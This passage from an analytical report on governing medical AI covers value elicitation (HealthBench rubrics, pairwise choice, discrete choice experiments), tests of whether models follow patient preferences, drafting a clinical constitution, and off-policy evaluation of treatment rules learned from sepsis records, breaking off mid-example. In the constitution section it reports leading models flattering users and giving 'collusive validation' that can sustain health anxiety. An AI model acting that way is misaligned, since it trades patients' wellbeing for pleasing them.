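| Rubric | Usually physicians | List what a good answer to a case should contain or avoid, and give each item points | A score for any answer to that case | Whatever patients would have listed |
| Choice between two answers | Clinicians or other raters | Pick the better answer | A ranking of models or answers | The reason for the choice |
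| Discrete choice experiment | Patients, clinicians or both | Choose between invented treatments that differ in several features | A weight for each feature | Anything the designers left off the list |
| Deliberative panel | A small mixed group | Hear evidence, argue and recommend | A recommendation with reasons | People who can't attend or don't speak up |
| Individual preference record | One patient | State wishes and priorities in advance | Guidance for that patient | Later changes of mind, and patients nobody asked |

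### Rubrics and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test health chatbots, is probably the largest rubric exercise in medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make a model fail. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

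A rubric for the man with the sudden headache who takes a blood thinner might give 10 points for sending him to emergency care and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 8 for telling him he can wait. An answer that sends him to emergency care without asking anything scores 10 out of 15. An answer that asks the question and then tells him to wait scores −3 out of 15, which lowers the model's average over all the conversations. These points are value judgements, like B and H. A physician more worried about crowded emergency departments would choose different ones.

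HealthBench also shows how far physicians agree once the criteria exist. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 of the physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, compared with about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23) if they had said yes at random at their actual rate of 77%. On OpenAI's own measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, the grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the grader, but the physicians it was compared with often disagreed themselves.

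Physicians disagreed most over whether an answer should have sought more context (30.0% of cases) and over emergency referrals (25.8%). The headache chatbot has to make both decisions. Hardly any of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others, and missing information mattered more. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases when a question was ambiguous or lacked necessary details, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain.

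Before a governing body treats a split among its clinicians as a clash of values, it should fill in the missing details and ask again. This will resolve only some of the disagreement, since these categories explained about 3% of the variation. Nearly every case had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from physicians who would have answered differently on another day. A hospital that runs its own exercise can easily check this by having graders repeat a few cases.

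In 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, for questions that clinicians ask. Its developers reduced 15,079 conversations to 525 cases (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, in *MDIA*). About a third of the cases came from doctors looking for weaknesses, and the developers deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access.

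OpenAI built this test and scored its own models on it, which is one reason for caution. Another is that scores can change with the grader. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company selling a rival system, found that their score rose from 62.7 to 65.9 when a different model did the grading. The physicians' result is the most interesting for learning what clinicians want. Physicians wrote both the criteria and the answers, yet the answers earned less than half the points. Perhaps the rubrics describe better care than doctors have time to give, or perhaps they reward thoroughness that doctors reasonably leave out. Patients could help determine which explanation is right, but physicians wrote the criteria for both tests.

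Writing criteria also takes a lot of physicians' time. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a language model drafts each rubric, physicians correct it, and the developers turn recurring patterns into reusable principles, which can help to train a model as well as test it. Correcting a draft is faster than writing a rubric, but physicians who do so are less likely to think of criteria the draft omits. It would be sensible to have a few clinicians write rubrics without a draft and compare the two sets.

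### Choosing between two answers

Picking the better of two answers takes seconds, and clinicians can use their own questions. On the platform MedArena, a clinician types a question, reads answers from two randomly chosen models, and picks one, calls a tie, or rejects both. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 of these verdicts from 357 clinicians. A standard statistical method then gives each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other.

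The drawback is that a choice doesn't show why the clinician made it. Clinicians explained only 153 of their choices. About a third of those explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The answers they preferred were longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), and bold text and lists also affected their choices. Adjusting for style hardly changed the ranking of the models, so the clinicians weren't simply rewarding length. Still, a model trained on choices like these will probably learn to favour certain formatting along with whatever clinical judgement the choices reflect.

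Clinicians also chose without knowing what happened to the patient, and patients had no say.

### Discrete choice experiments

A discrete choice experiment gets closer to B and H because it makes people trade one thing for another. In *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied preferences for type 2 diabetes drugs among 1,784 patients and 168 physicians in China. Each question offered two hypothetical drugs that differed in seven features, including the fall in blood sugar, the risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), protection for the heart, and monthly cost. The researchers inferred how much people cared about cost from their choices, without asking them directly.

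The resulting weights can predict which of two drugs someone would choose. Suppose the drugs are alike except that one protects the heart and costs 400 yuan (about $56) more a month. For the average patient, heart protection adds 0.84 to a drug's appeal and each extra 100 yuan subtracts 0.40, so the more expensive drug scores 0.84 − 4 × 0.40 = −0.76 relative to the other. For the average physician, it scores 0.94 − 4 × 0.11 = +0.50. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts these scores into the probability of choosing the more expensive drug, which is about 32% for the patient and 62% for the physician.

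Overall, cost accounted for 31.6% of the importance that patients gave to the seven features, more than twice as much as any other feature. Physicians cared most about hypoglycaemia (22.9%) and heart protection (21.9%). These are averages, and Xiang and colleagues found six groups of patients with distinct priorities. Patients in the largest group, 31% of the sample, chose mainly on cost and were more likely to live in rural areas. No group of physicians corresponded to it, so a system that learned its values from these physicians would have missed the priorities of nearly a third of the patients.

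Physicians are sometimes good judges of what patients want. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, physicians predicted patients' choices between treatments, and their predictions closely matched the patients' own answers. This task differed from the one in the diabetes study, which asked physicians for their own preferences. The result suggests that a body that can only reach clinicians could easily improve its inquiry by asking them both what they would choose and what their patients would choose.

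The method can only weigh features that the designers thought to include. Someone who avoids injections because a relative misused needles has to express that as a general preference for pills. The choices are also hypothetical, so people may say they would pay more for a drug than they actually would at the pharmacy.

### Panels and individual patients

A deliberative panel gives people time to think. A hospital might bring together twenty patients, carers and clinicians for a few days, let them question specialists about headaches, and ask how many needless emergency visits they would accept to catch one bleed in the brain. If they settle on 50, then B is 50 times H, and the chatbot should send people to the emergency department when the risk of a bleed exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Unlike a survey, a panel also produces reasons, which the people writing the principles can apply to cases the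 panel never discussed.

The disadvantages of a panel are that confident people talk more, the briefing papers shape the debate, and people who work shifts or are seriously ill may not be able to come. The panel also produces only one threshold for everybody.

A system could give the two patients at 18% risk different recommendations only if it had a record of each patient's preferences. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured profile that combines advance directives, a values survey and an optional questionnaire about the patient's ethical views. It also proposes that systems update the profile as circumstances change, which seems essential because people often see a treatment differently once they need it. But a patient in septic shock can't help update a profile, and many patients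 will never have completed one.

### Whether models act on the values they are given

Recording a preference is of little use if it doesn't affect the system's recommendations. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two patient cases and added a statement of what the patient cared about, such as quality of life over length of life. Every reply acknowledged the patient's wishes, but the models' ratings of the recommended treatment's aggressiveness moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. In more than a third of one model's tests, the rating didn't shift in the direction the patient's wishes implied. Making a model list the patient's values before answering didn't help.

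This was a small pilot, the models rated their own recommendations, and nobody established how large the shift should have been. But the results suggest that a hospital shouldn't accept "I understand that quality of life matters to you" as evidence that a system has taken the patient's preference into account. The hospital can test this by changing only the stated preference and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

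The models also differed when no preference was stated. GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A hospital that picks a supplier is therefore also picking a default level of aggressiveness, probably without knowing it. Basu describes a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels, that would disclose these defaults. His results suggest that a label would need a separate entry for each branch of medicine, since GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case.

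In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared models with physicians. They assembled 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. They labelled each option by whether it promotes or violates autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Twenty-five US physicians and 12 models chose between the options, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each gave to the four values.

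In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. In about four-fifths of the dilemmas, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine of the ten times it was asked, and it was no less consistent where physicians disagreed. A patient who is unhappy with one doctor's advice can see another, but asking the same chatbot again will usually produce the same answer.

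Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 44%. These percentages are less certain than they appear. When other physicians relabelled the options, any two of them agreed only 59% of the time about which values were at stake, and the new labels changed the top-ranked value for half the models. The finding about which models were furthest from the physicians was more robust. No patients took part, so a model that matches these physicians could still have very different priorities from the patients it advises.

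*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) draws more than 18,000 health situations and questions from surveys, polls and moral scenarios to test how well models reflect the public's values. One asks what a parent should do about an overweight twelve-year-old who refuses to diet. It tests whether a model covers the range of values that bear on a situation, whether it can adopt a particular value on request, and whether its answers match the spread of opinion in a population. The best of the eight models covered about 41% of the relevant values. Those models are now old, and the newer ones that Chandak and colleagues tested did much better on a different measure of coverage. But the newer models still made the same recommendation nearly every time, so a model can discuss both sides fully while recommending only one.

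### Why past practice is a poor stand-in

What happens to a patient depends on people's values, but also on what the doctor believes, what the hospital has available and what the patient can afford. This makes it hard for a system to infer values from records of what clinicians have done, although records are plentiful and using them avoids the difficulties of asking people. Chandak and colleagues cite research that found doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment to be the strongest predictor of regional differences in US health spending, stronger than patients' preferences.

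A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Many US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's future health costs, assuming that people who need more care cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score, and fewer of them got the extra help than their health warranted. The algorithm predicted costs quite well, so checking the accuracy of its predictions would not have revealed that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

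Treatment thresholds have the same problem. If a patient with an 18% risk isn't taking the drug, the record can't show whether she considered it and declined, couldn't pay for it, or never heard of it. In the Chinese diabetes study, if a patient from the largest group took the cheapest drug, her records would make her look like someone who didn't care about heart protection. Software trained on those records would stop recommending drugs that protect the heart to people like her, even if the price fell. Records are still needed to estimate p and to show where practice varies enough to make it worth asking people why.

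### When the answers conflict

A body that asks enough people will get conflicting answers, and it then has to choose how to combine them.

A system can follow the majority view. This works well for a minimum standard of safety, where nearly all clinicians agree. Almost any group of doctors would send a man to the hospital if he takes a blood thinner and has a sudden headache, and one dissenter shouldn't weaken that standard. A majority of 55 to 45 is much weaker grounds for giving every patient the same recommendation. Who votes also matters, since it would be strange for physicians to outvote patients on what a patient should accept in exchange for heart protection.

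Alternatively, it can accept a range of answers. A rubric can give full marks to either of two recommendations, and a chatbot can explain why reasonable people choose differently. This suits systems that inform people, but it is less useful when a clinician has to decide within the hour whether to start vasopressin. Someone also still has to decide which answers fall within the range. A long list of options can also give a frightened patient more to work through without helping them.

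The system can also defer to the patient. This is the natural choice when the benefit and the harm fall on the same person, as they do for the two patients at 18% risk. It gets harder when a patient wants something likely to hurt them. Bisson and colleagues imagine a man with advanced pancreatic cancer who asks for aggressive treatment after two rounds have failed, although a third would offer little extra survival and have serious side effects. Overriding him ignores his wishes, but simply complying may hasten his death. A good doctor would ask what he is hoping for, which might be a few more weeks to see a grandchild born. A system that only reads his preference profile won't find that out. Deference also can't settle who gets a scarce bed or organ, because giving it to one patient means denying it to another who wants it.

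Some researchers suggest that a model should recommend each option about as often as physicians do. The advice a patient receives would then depend on chance, so two people with identical wishes could be told different things. Chandak and colleagues discuss consulting several models with different priorities instead. They point out that choosing the models and weighting their votes would be a value judgement, and that nobody yet knows whether the combined advice would be better.

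The three options work best for different decisions, so a body can use all of them if it says in advance which applies where. For the headache chatbot, clinicians' near-unanimous judgements could set the minimum, a panel could set the threshold for cases above it, and the patient could decide anything that affects only him, such as whether to try a painkiller first for an ordinary headache. The body should also record how close each vote was. A criterion that 95% of clinicians supported looks the same as one that 55% supported once both are written as principles, and anyone who later has to resolve a conflict between them will want to know the difference.

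## Writing principles specific enough to guide behaviour

A hospital that knows what its clinicians and patients want still has to put it into words that can guide a system. Adopting one of the sets of principles that several bodies have published for medical AI would help the hospital run an AI project, but would leave open most of what the system does when it deals with a patient.

### What existing codes require

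In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) set out six principles for AI in health, including protecting autonomy and promoting wellbeing. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) applies them to large multimodal models, foundation models that can handle images and other data as well as text. WHO wants developers to design such models for "well-defined tasks" and suggests involving patients in the design through "human oversight colleges". It also warns that a model's answers may change over time, and wants governments to require independent audits after release. The requirement about tasks suits a product built on a general-purpose model better than the model itself, which people value because it can handle tasks that weren't defined in advance.

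The World Medical Association (WMA), which represents national medical associations, focuses on who makes decisions. WMA (2025) requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs before they affect care and to keep final authority over them, a principle it calls "physician-in-the-loop". Yet in the same statement, the WMA accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently if a human remains accountable. Utah's autonomous prescription renewals would fail the physician-review requirement but might be acceptable on these terms. For systems that learn, the WMA mainly asks for monitoring, since performance can drift even when the patient population stays the same.

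The American Medical Association (AMA)'s 2024 policy report, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, warns that language models change so often that they may answer the same case differently from one day to the next. The AMA's principles deal mostly with oversight, liability, privacy and disclosure. They call for disclosure when AI directly affects a patient's care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA releases principles for AI use*. A separate AMA policy, reported in Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools*, adds that an explainable algorithm still needs other evidence of safety, such as randomised trials. That would apply to the vasopressin rule, because knowing which measurements drive its recommendations doesn't show that patients do better.

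The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) consists of ten principles and six commitments, such as "ensure equity" and "monitor performance". The commitments are deliberately short because the code draws on a theory that people who follow a few simple rules can change a complex system. The code describes itself as a "touchstone" for organisations developing their own, so hospitals are evidently meant to add to it.

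Bisson and colleagues, who proposed the patient preference profiles, published six interventions in March 2026 that describe mechanisms more concretely. A separate "ethical reasoning module" would review an AI agent's decisions and record the trade-offs. A human would get involved at predefined thresholds, such as an irreversible outcome. Ethics committees would receive tools for reviewing the records, an international consortium would collect dilemmas for testing, and regulators would supervise time-limited trials in real clinics. But the proposal doesn't supply the basis the module needs for choosing between a patient's wishes and avoiding harm.

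Nearly all these clauses cover how organisations should build, buy and supervise a system, and only a few concern what the system says to a patient. WHO, for instance, recommends reminding users that a machine produced the content, and suggests that consumer law could stop models from using phrases such as "I think".

### Two developers who both comply

Suppose a woman has palpitations, and her doctor has examined her, recorded her heart rhythm and found nothing wrong. Every evening, she asks a health assistant whether her heart is all right. One developer's assistant tells her each time, warmly and accurately, that her tests were normal. Another developer's assistant answers fully the first two times. After that, it asks whether anything has changed and, if nothing has, talks about the worry instead of repeating the answer. Both developers can honestly argue that they follow the codes.

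| Requirement | Assistant that answers every time | Assistant that stops repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protect autonomy (WHO) | She gets the information she asks for | She depends less on the assistant |
| Monitor performance (WMA) | The developer tracks whether answers stay accurate | The developer tracks whether she worries less |
| Disclose the use of AI (AMA) | She knows that AI wrote the answer | She knows that AI wrote the answer |
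| Achieve "the intended improvement" (National Academy of Medicine) | She is calmer tonight | She is calmer in three months |
| Record ethical trade-offs (Bisson and colleagues) | The record shows that her request came first | The record shows that her long-term wellbeing came first |

Synapse's blog post *Top leaders in health and technology just developed an AI code* (2025) praises much of the Academy's code but argues that "the intended improvement" needs further definition. Otherwise, each developer can choose an improvement that its product already achieves.

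### The case for a clinical constitution

In *Alignment Plausibility* (July 2026), Williams, Zannone and Mateen argue that the constitutions AI companies write for their models are too general to produce good clinical behaviour, even when they mention the user's wellbeing. These constitutions don't specify, for example, that a model should withhold reassurance that would reinforce avoidance, or that it should gently challenge a distorted belief.

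Therapists who treat health anxiety know this problem well. The woman feels better when the assistant tells her that her heart is fine, but the doubt returns, and she asks again because asking helped last time. She may also start avoiding stairs, and then she never finds out that the fluttering would have passed harmlessly. Each reply is kind and correct, but together they may keep her anxiety going.

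Where a constitution doesn't cover such cases, Williams and colleagues expect the general aim of being helpful to take over, reinforced by the commercial value of returning users. They propose a clinical constitution that puts long-term wellbeing before immediate reassurance, autonomy before dependency, and honest engagement before "collusive validation". Professional codes and therapeutic frameworks already contain these values, so the drafters would mostly be translating them for a model. Writing them down also makes them easier for clinicians, regulators and patients from other cultures to challenge. The constitution would be one part of what the paper calls alignment plausibility, a reasoned case that a system's values, training and oversight together support safe outcomes.

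Williams and colleagues argue that general principles fail, pointing out that leading models still tend to flatter and agree with users despite commitments against it. But a commitment not to flatter people is already fairly specific, so the fault may lie in the training rather than the wording. They partly concede this by accepting that even an ideal constitution would reach the model only through a chain of other models' judgements. They also report no experiment in which a detailed clinical text improved a model's behaviour more than a general one did. The more modest argument that detailed principles are easier to test seems stronger. Anyone can check whether an assistant has given the same reassurance five times, but it is very hard to test one against "promote wellbeing".

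### Objections to a detailed text

Detailed principles can become rigid rules. If the constitution requires an assistant to refuse reassurance after the second request, the assistant may brush off a woman who mentions on the third evening that she nearly fainted. A longer text also creates more conflicts. Ten principles form 45 pairs that could conflict, and forty form 780, too many for a committee to rank one by one. This supports the Academy's preference for a few simple rules, although its rules are meant for people, who can use years of training to interpret them. It is probably better to write few principles and put the detail into their reasons, exceptions and examples. If the text explains that repeated reassurance can keep a worry going, a reader can see that a near-faint is a different matter, and a model trained on the explanation is more likely to treat it differently too.

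A single text could also impose one culture or school of therapy. A cognitive behavioural therapist would usually hold back reassurance. A psychodynamic therapist might ask what the woman's heart means to her, particularly if her father died of a heart attack, and a family doctor might think that one more kind word does no harm. Williams and colleagues answer that a clinical constitution "must not be monolithic". It should allow a defensible range of therapeutic approaches and reflect the cultures the model serves, while setting a minimum standard of behaviour for all of them. The WMA similarly accepts different cultural approaches as long as they respect fundamental principles such as human dignity.

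This answer is good as far as the text goes, but an assistant can give only one reply at a time, so somebody has to choose within the range. Chandak and colleagues found uniform recommendations, so a text that permits several approaches could still produce a system that uses only one. The constitution therefore needs to state who chooses. The woman and her clinician could choose together, or the hospital could set a default that patients may change. People from different cultures may also disagree about the minimum standard, though few would object to sending someone who has fainted to a doctor.

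The professions may also write in their own interest. The WMA's statement gives physicians the final say over every output, protects their wellbeing, and opposes making the use of AI a condition of licensing or payment. The AMA supports a ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but "strongly opposed" new liability for physicians who use them, and its principles began as advocacy principles drafted by its Council on Legislation. None of this makes the clauses wrong. Exhausted doctors endanger patients, and the AMA's demand that insurers' automated systems leave room for human review protects patients as well as doctors' authority. But a clause that sends every worried patient back to a doctor also creates work for doctors, and readers can't tell from its wording whether safety was the reason for it.

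Excluding the professions wouldn't solve this, because developers and many academics have interests too. The six interventions come from a paper whose corresponding author works for Natera, a genetic-testing company, and three of the other five authors declare ties to industry. A governing body can at least publish its drafters' interests and require each clause to include an explanation of how it benefits patients, so that patients can say whether they agree.

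### Drafting one principle

Suppose the hospital wants a principle for the woman with palpitations. The drafters should first state the value in words specific enough to disagree with: "Help patients live with worry about a symptom that a clinician has assessed, instead of relieving the worry each time they ask." They should then give the reason, which is that repeated relief can keep the worry going. This factual claim comes from therapy with people, and Williams and colleagues cite no trial of an assistant that holds back reassurance, so the drafters should mark it as an assumption.

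They then describe the situations that the principle covers. It might apply when a clinician has assessed the symptom, the patient reports no change since then, and she has already had a full answer to the same question. The system has to be able to check each condition. If it can't see her medical record, it has to ask whether a clinician has assessed the symptom. If it keeps no memory between conversations, it will treat every evening's question as her first and can't follow the principle. The hospital would then have to add memory, with her permission, or limit the principle to questions she repeats within one conversation.

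The exceptions should cover patients who ask again for some reason other than anxiety, or for whom comfort matters more than breaking a habit:

- The symptom has changed, or a new one has appeared.
- The patient didn't understand the earlier answer.
- The patient has dementia and doesn't remember asking.
- The patient is dying.
- A clinician has asked the patient to report the symptom regularly.

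Clinicians would probably think of most of these. A patient whose doctors once dismissed a real illness as anxiety might insist that the first exception cover any change, however small it seems.

This principle should rank below the principle that patients with warning signs need urgent care. It should also rank below honesty, so that the assistant never pretends to doubt her results to discourage her from asking. It should rank above the general aim of being helpful and any commercial target for how often people use the product.

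Ranking the principle against autonomy is harder. The woman might say that she knows it's a habit and wants to hear the answer anyway. A flat refusal would be paternalistic, but if the assistant gives in every night, the principle achieves nothing. She and her clinician could decide in advance, on a day when she feels calm, how the assistant should respond. Without a plan, the assistant could explain its concern once and then answer briefly.

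The drafters should attach an example such as the following. On the fourth evening, the woman asks again whether the fluttering means heart disease. The assistant asks whether anything has changed, and she says no. It tells her that its answer is the same and that hearing it again would probably help only for a while. It asks what set off the worry tonight, reminds her of the breathing exercise her clinician suggested, and offers to save the question for her next appointment.

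In the counterexample, she asks the same question in the same words but adds that she nearly fainted on the stairs. An assistant that treats this as another request for reassurance has misapplied the principle, because her symptoms have changed and she needs urgent medical attention. A second counterexample would be useful for the opposite mistake, where nothing has changed but the assistant says only that it has already answered and ends the conversation, leaving her without reassurance or help with the worry.

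The last step is an observable test, which can use scripted patients. In some conversations, the patient's condition stays the same, and clinicians check whether the assistant has asked about new symptoms by the third request, acknowledged the worry and avoided merely repeating itself. In others, the script introduces a warning sign at an unpredictable point, and the assistant must direct the patient to urgent care. An assistant that always reassures will fail both tests, while one that always deflects may do well on the first but will fail the second.

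The test should include more conversations of the second kind, because an error there could be fatal. By the same calculation as for Utah's prescription reviews, 50 conversations without a failure would still allow a failure rate of almost 6%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300. Counting how often real patients ask for reassurance would be a poor substitute for this test. The woman may ask less often because she worries less, or because she has found another chatbot that tells her what she wants to hear.

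### Who drafts and who consents

The Academy's steering committee drew up its code from a review of the literature and other guidance, then published the draft for public comment. The AMA's staff, several specialty societies and outside experts refined its principles. Williams and colleagues want the relevant professions to help develop a clinical constitution, informed by deliberation among people with lived experience. This would give patients more influence than a comment period, but if their deliberation only informs the constitution, the professions could still decide what it says.

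When a principle withholds something patients ask for, it would be better if patients helped draft it and had votes. The group for this principle might include a heart specialist, a family doctor, therapists from at least two schools of therapy, people who have recovered from health anxiety, and people whose serious illness a doctor missed. The two patient groups have experienced opposite mistakes, so they are likely to object to different clauses. The developer's engineers should attend to explain what the system can detect, but they shouldn't vote on what counts as good care.

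The hospital's board can adopt the text, but that doesn't mean the patients have consented. The WMA allows for "consent for governance", in which patients who can't reasonably follow the technical details trust their physicians, institutions and regulators to protect them. This seems adequate for a clause about audit records but less so here, because the woman will notice that the assistant has stopped answering her question and may feel rejected. When she first uses the assistant, it should explain the approach and let her decline. It should also tell her how to reach a person, since the WMA says that patients should be able to refuse AI-mediated care and ask for a human assessment where feasible.

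### Recording dissent and amending the text

Besides the size of each vote, the drafters should record the minority's reasons and preferred wording, and what evidence would change their minds. A trial could settle a therapist's objection if she doubts that reassurance from software feeds anxiety, but not if she thinks adults should get the answers they ask for. In that case, the hospital may want to offer patients a choice. Published codes rarely include this information. Korsen (2025), in *AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine Presented*, notes that the Academy's code gives the views of individual contributors and isn't a formal consensus position. A hospital can infer that some contributors may have disagreed, but not what they disagreed about.

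Professional bodies revise their texts slowly. The WMA adopted its previous statement on AI in 2019 and replaced it in 2025. WHO has promised to update its guidance as the technology changes. A hospital's supplier may replace the underlying model several times in that period, so an annual review isn't enough, and the text should list events that reopen a principle early. For the reassurance principle, these might be:

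- a patient comes to harm after the assistant held back reassurance
- a trial supports or undermines the assumption that reassurance keeps the worry going
- patients from one language or cultural group decline the approach much more often than others
- the assistant gains or loses its memory of earlier conversations

Williams and colleagues include a similar link in their proposal. In their worked example, a fictional therapy product called TheraGPT, any misalignment that oversight detects triggers a revision of the values, the training or both. When a system fails its test, the easiest fix is often to relax the principle's wording until the system passes, so the hospital should first try changing the system. It should amend the principle only if the drafting group, including its patients, concludes that the behaviour the principle requires is wrong. In an emergency, a safety officer could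 suspend the principle for a few weeks until the group can meet. The hospital should also keep every earlier version, because old test results are hard to interpret without the wording that applied at the time.

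## Judging a treatment rule learned from patient records

Nobody can read the vasopressin rule as they would a written principle, so a medical body has to judge it by how patients fare. At first, the only evidence is old records of patients whose doctors weren't following the rule.

### How software derives a rule from records

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains the method using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs. Every four hours, the software had to choose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

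The researchers first had to describe the patient's condition at each decision, which they call the state. They used 47 facts and measurements, so hardly any two patients matched exactly. In their main tests, they sorted these conditions into 750 groups and counted all the patients in a group as being in the same state. The possible actions were the 25 combinations of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. They set the reward at +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, and gave no reward before then.

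The software then works backwards from the final scores. Suppose that in one group, 80% of the patients who received a vasopressor moved to a group with an average final score of +60, and 20% moved to a group with an average of −40. The score for giving the drug is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40. If 60% of the untreated patients moved to the better group and the rest to the worse one, the score for waiting is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 20, so the rule for this group is to give the drug. A new recommendation for one group changes the scores of the groups whose patients move into it, so the software repeats the calculation until the recommendations stop changing.

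The resulting rule can depend heavily on choices that seem minor. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from four other random starting points, the new rules agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement with the original rule fell to 14%. The rules also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of them had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the software selected an option that doctors had hardly ever tried.

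The vasopressin software estimated its scores with a statistical model instead of a table of groups. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study for intensive-care clinicians, points out that this method can also choose actions nobody took in similar patients, and that the researchers did not penalise such choices.

### The reward is a value judgement

Suppose one patient spends 25 of the first 28 days on a ventilator and is alive at 90 days. Another comes off all organ support after five days, goes home and dies on day 60. If the reward is survival at 90 days, the first patient counts as a success and the second as a failure. If the reward is the number of days free of organ support in the first 28, the first patient scores 3 and the second 23. Software trained on one reward could recommend different treatments from software trained on the other, and more data would not show which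 reward is right.

The vasopressin reward gave one point for every hour a patient survived and one to three points for each improved measurement, and it deducted 20 points for a death. The Bottom Line notes that, counting only deaths and hours survived, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). Few patients would consider these outcomes equal. A medical body should ask for this kind of comparison, because a clinician or patient can judge it without knowing any mathematics.

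### Estimating how the rule would have performed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a treatment rule would perform from the records of patients whom doctors treated in other ways. The most common method gives each record an importance weight. For each decision, the researchers divide the probability that the rule would choose the action the doctor took by the probability that doctors would choose it. They then multiply the results for all the decisions in the record:

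weight = (rule's probability ÷ doctors' probability) for decision 1 × the same for decision 2 × …

If the rule always recommends a single action, it gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. A record therefore has a weight of zero if a doctor disagreed with the rule even once. Suppose each record contains 10 decisions, and doctors agree with the rule half the time at each one. Each agreement doubles the weight, so a record in which doctors agreed with the rule all 10 times has a weight of 1,024. Only about 1 record in 1,024 will meet that condition, so 10,000 patients yield about 10. If two of those 10 died, the estimated mortality is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

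| Agreement at each decision | Usable records from 10,000 after 10 decisions | After 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 115 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 95% | 5,987 | 3,585 |

The more a treatment rule departs from current practice, the less evidence patient records provide about it. This is a problem because there would be little reason to adopt a rule that matched current practice.

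Gottesman and colleagues ran into this problem. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, only about 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients also had much shorter intensive care stays than average, so they weren't typical. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common action left only 167 usable patients.

When weights vary, the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one learned rule had an effective sample size of 1 among 500 patients, because a single patient had almost all the weight. A medical body should ask for this number before considering any estimate of benefit.

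The patients whose records match a rule can also bias the estimate of how well it works. Gottesman and colleagues found that, by one measure, the best rule for sepsis was never to give fluids or vasopressors. The only records that matched this rule came from patients well enough to need neither, and most of them survived.

Some methods keep every patient's record by using a model to predict what would have happened under the rule, but the model has little data on treatments that few patients received. One such model estimated the value of Gottesman and colleagues' learned rule at about 70, even though 50 would mean that nobody died.

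A simpler check compares death rates among patients whose doses were close to the one the rule recommended and patients whose doses were further away. Gottesman and colleagues found that mortality was lowest where the doses matched, as one would expect from a good rule. But they got similar curves when they drew the same graph for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody.

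### Hidden confounding

Even with plenty of usable records, a comparison can mislead if doctors knew something that the records leave out. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival. Of 200 patients whose records look identical, 100 received the right antibiotic promptly, and 20 died. The other 100 waited hours for it, and 40 died. Teams that gave the antibiotic promptly also tended to give vasopressin early, so 80 of the first 100 patients received vasopressin early, compared with 20 of the other 100.

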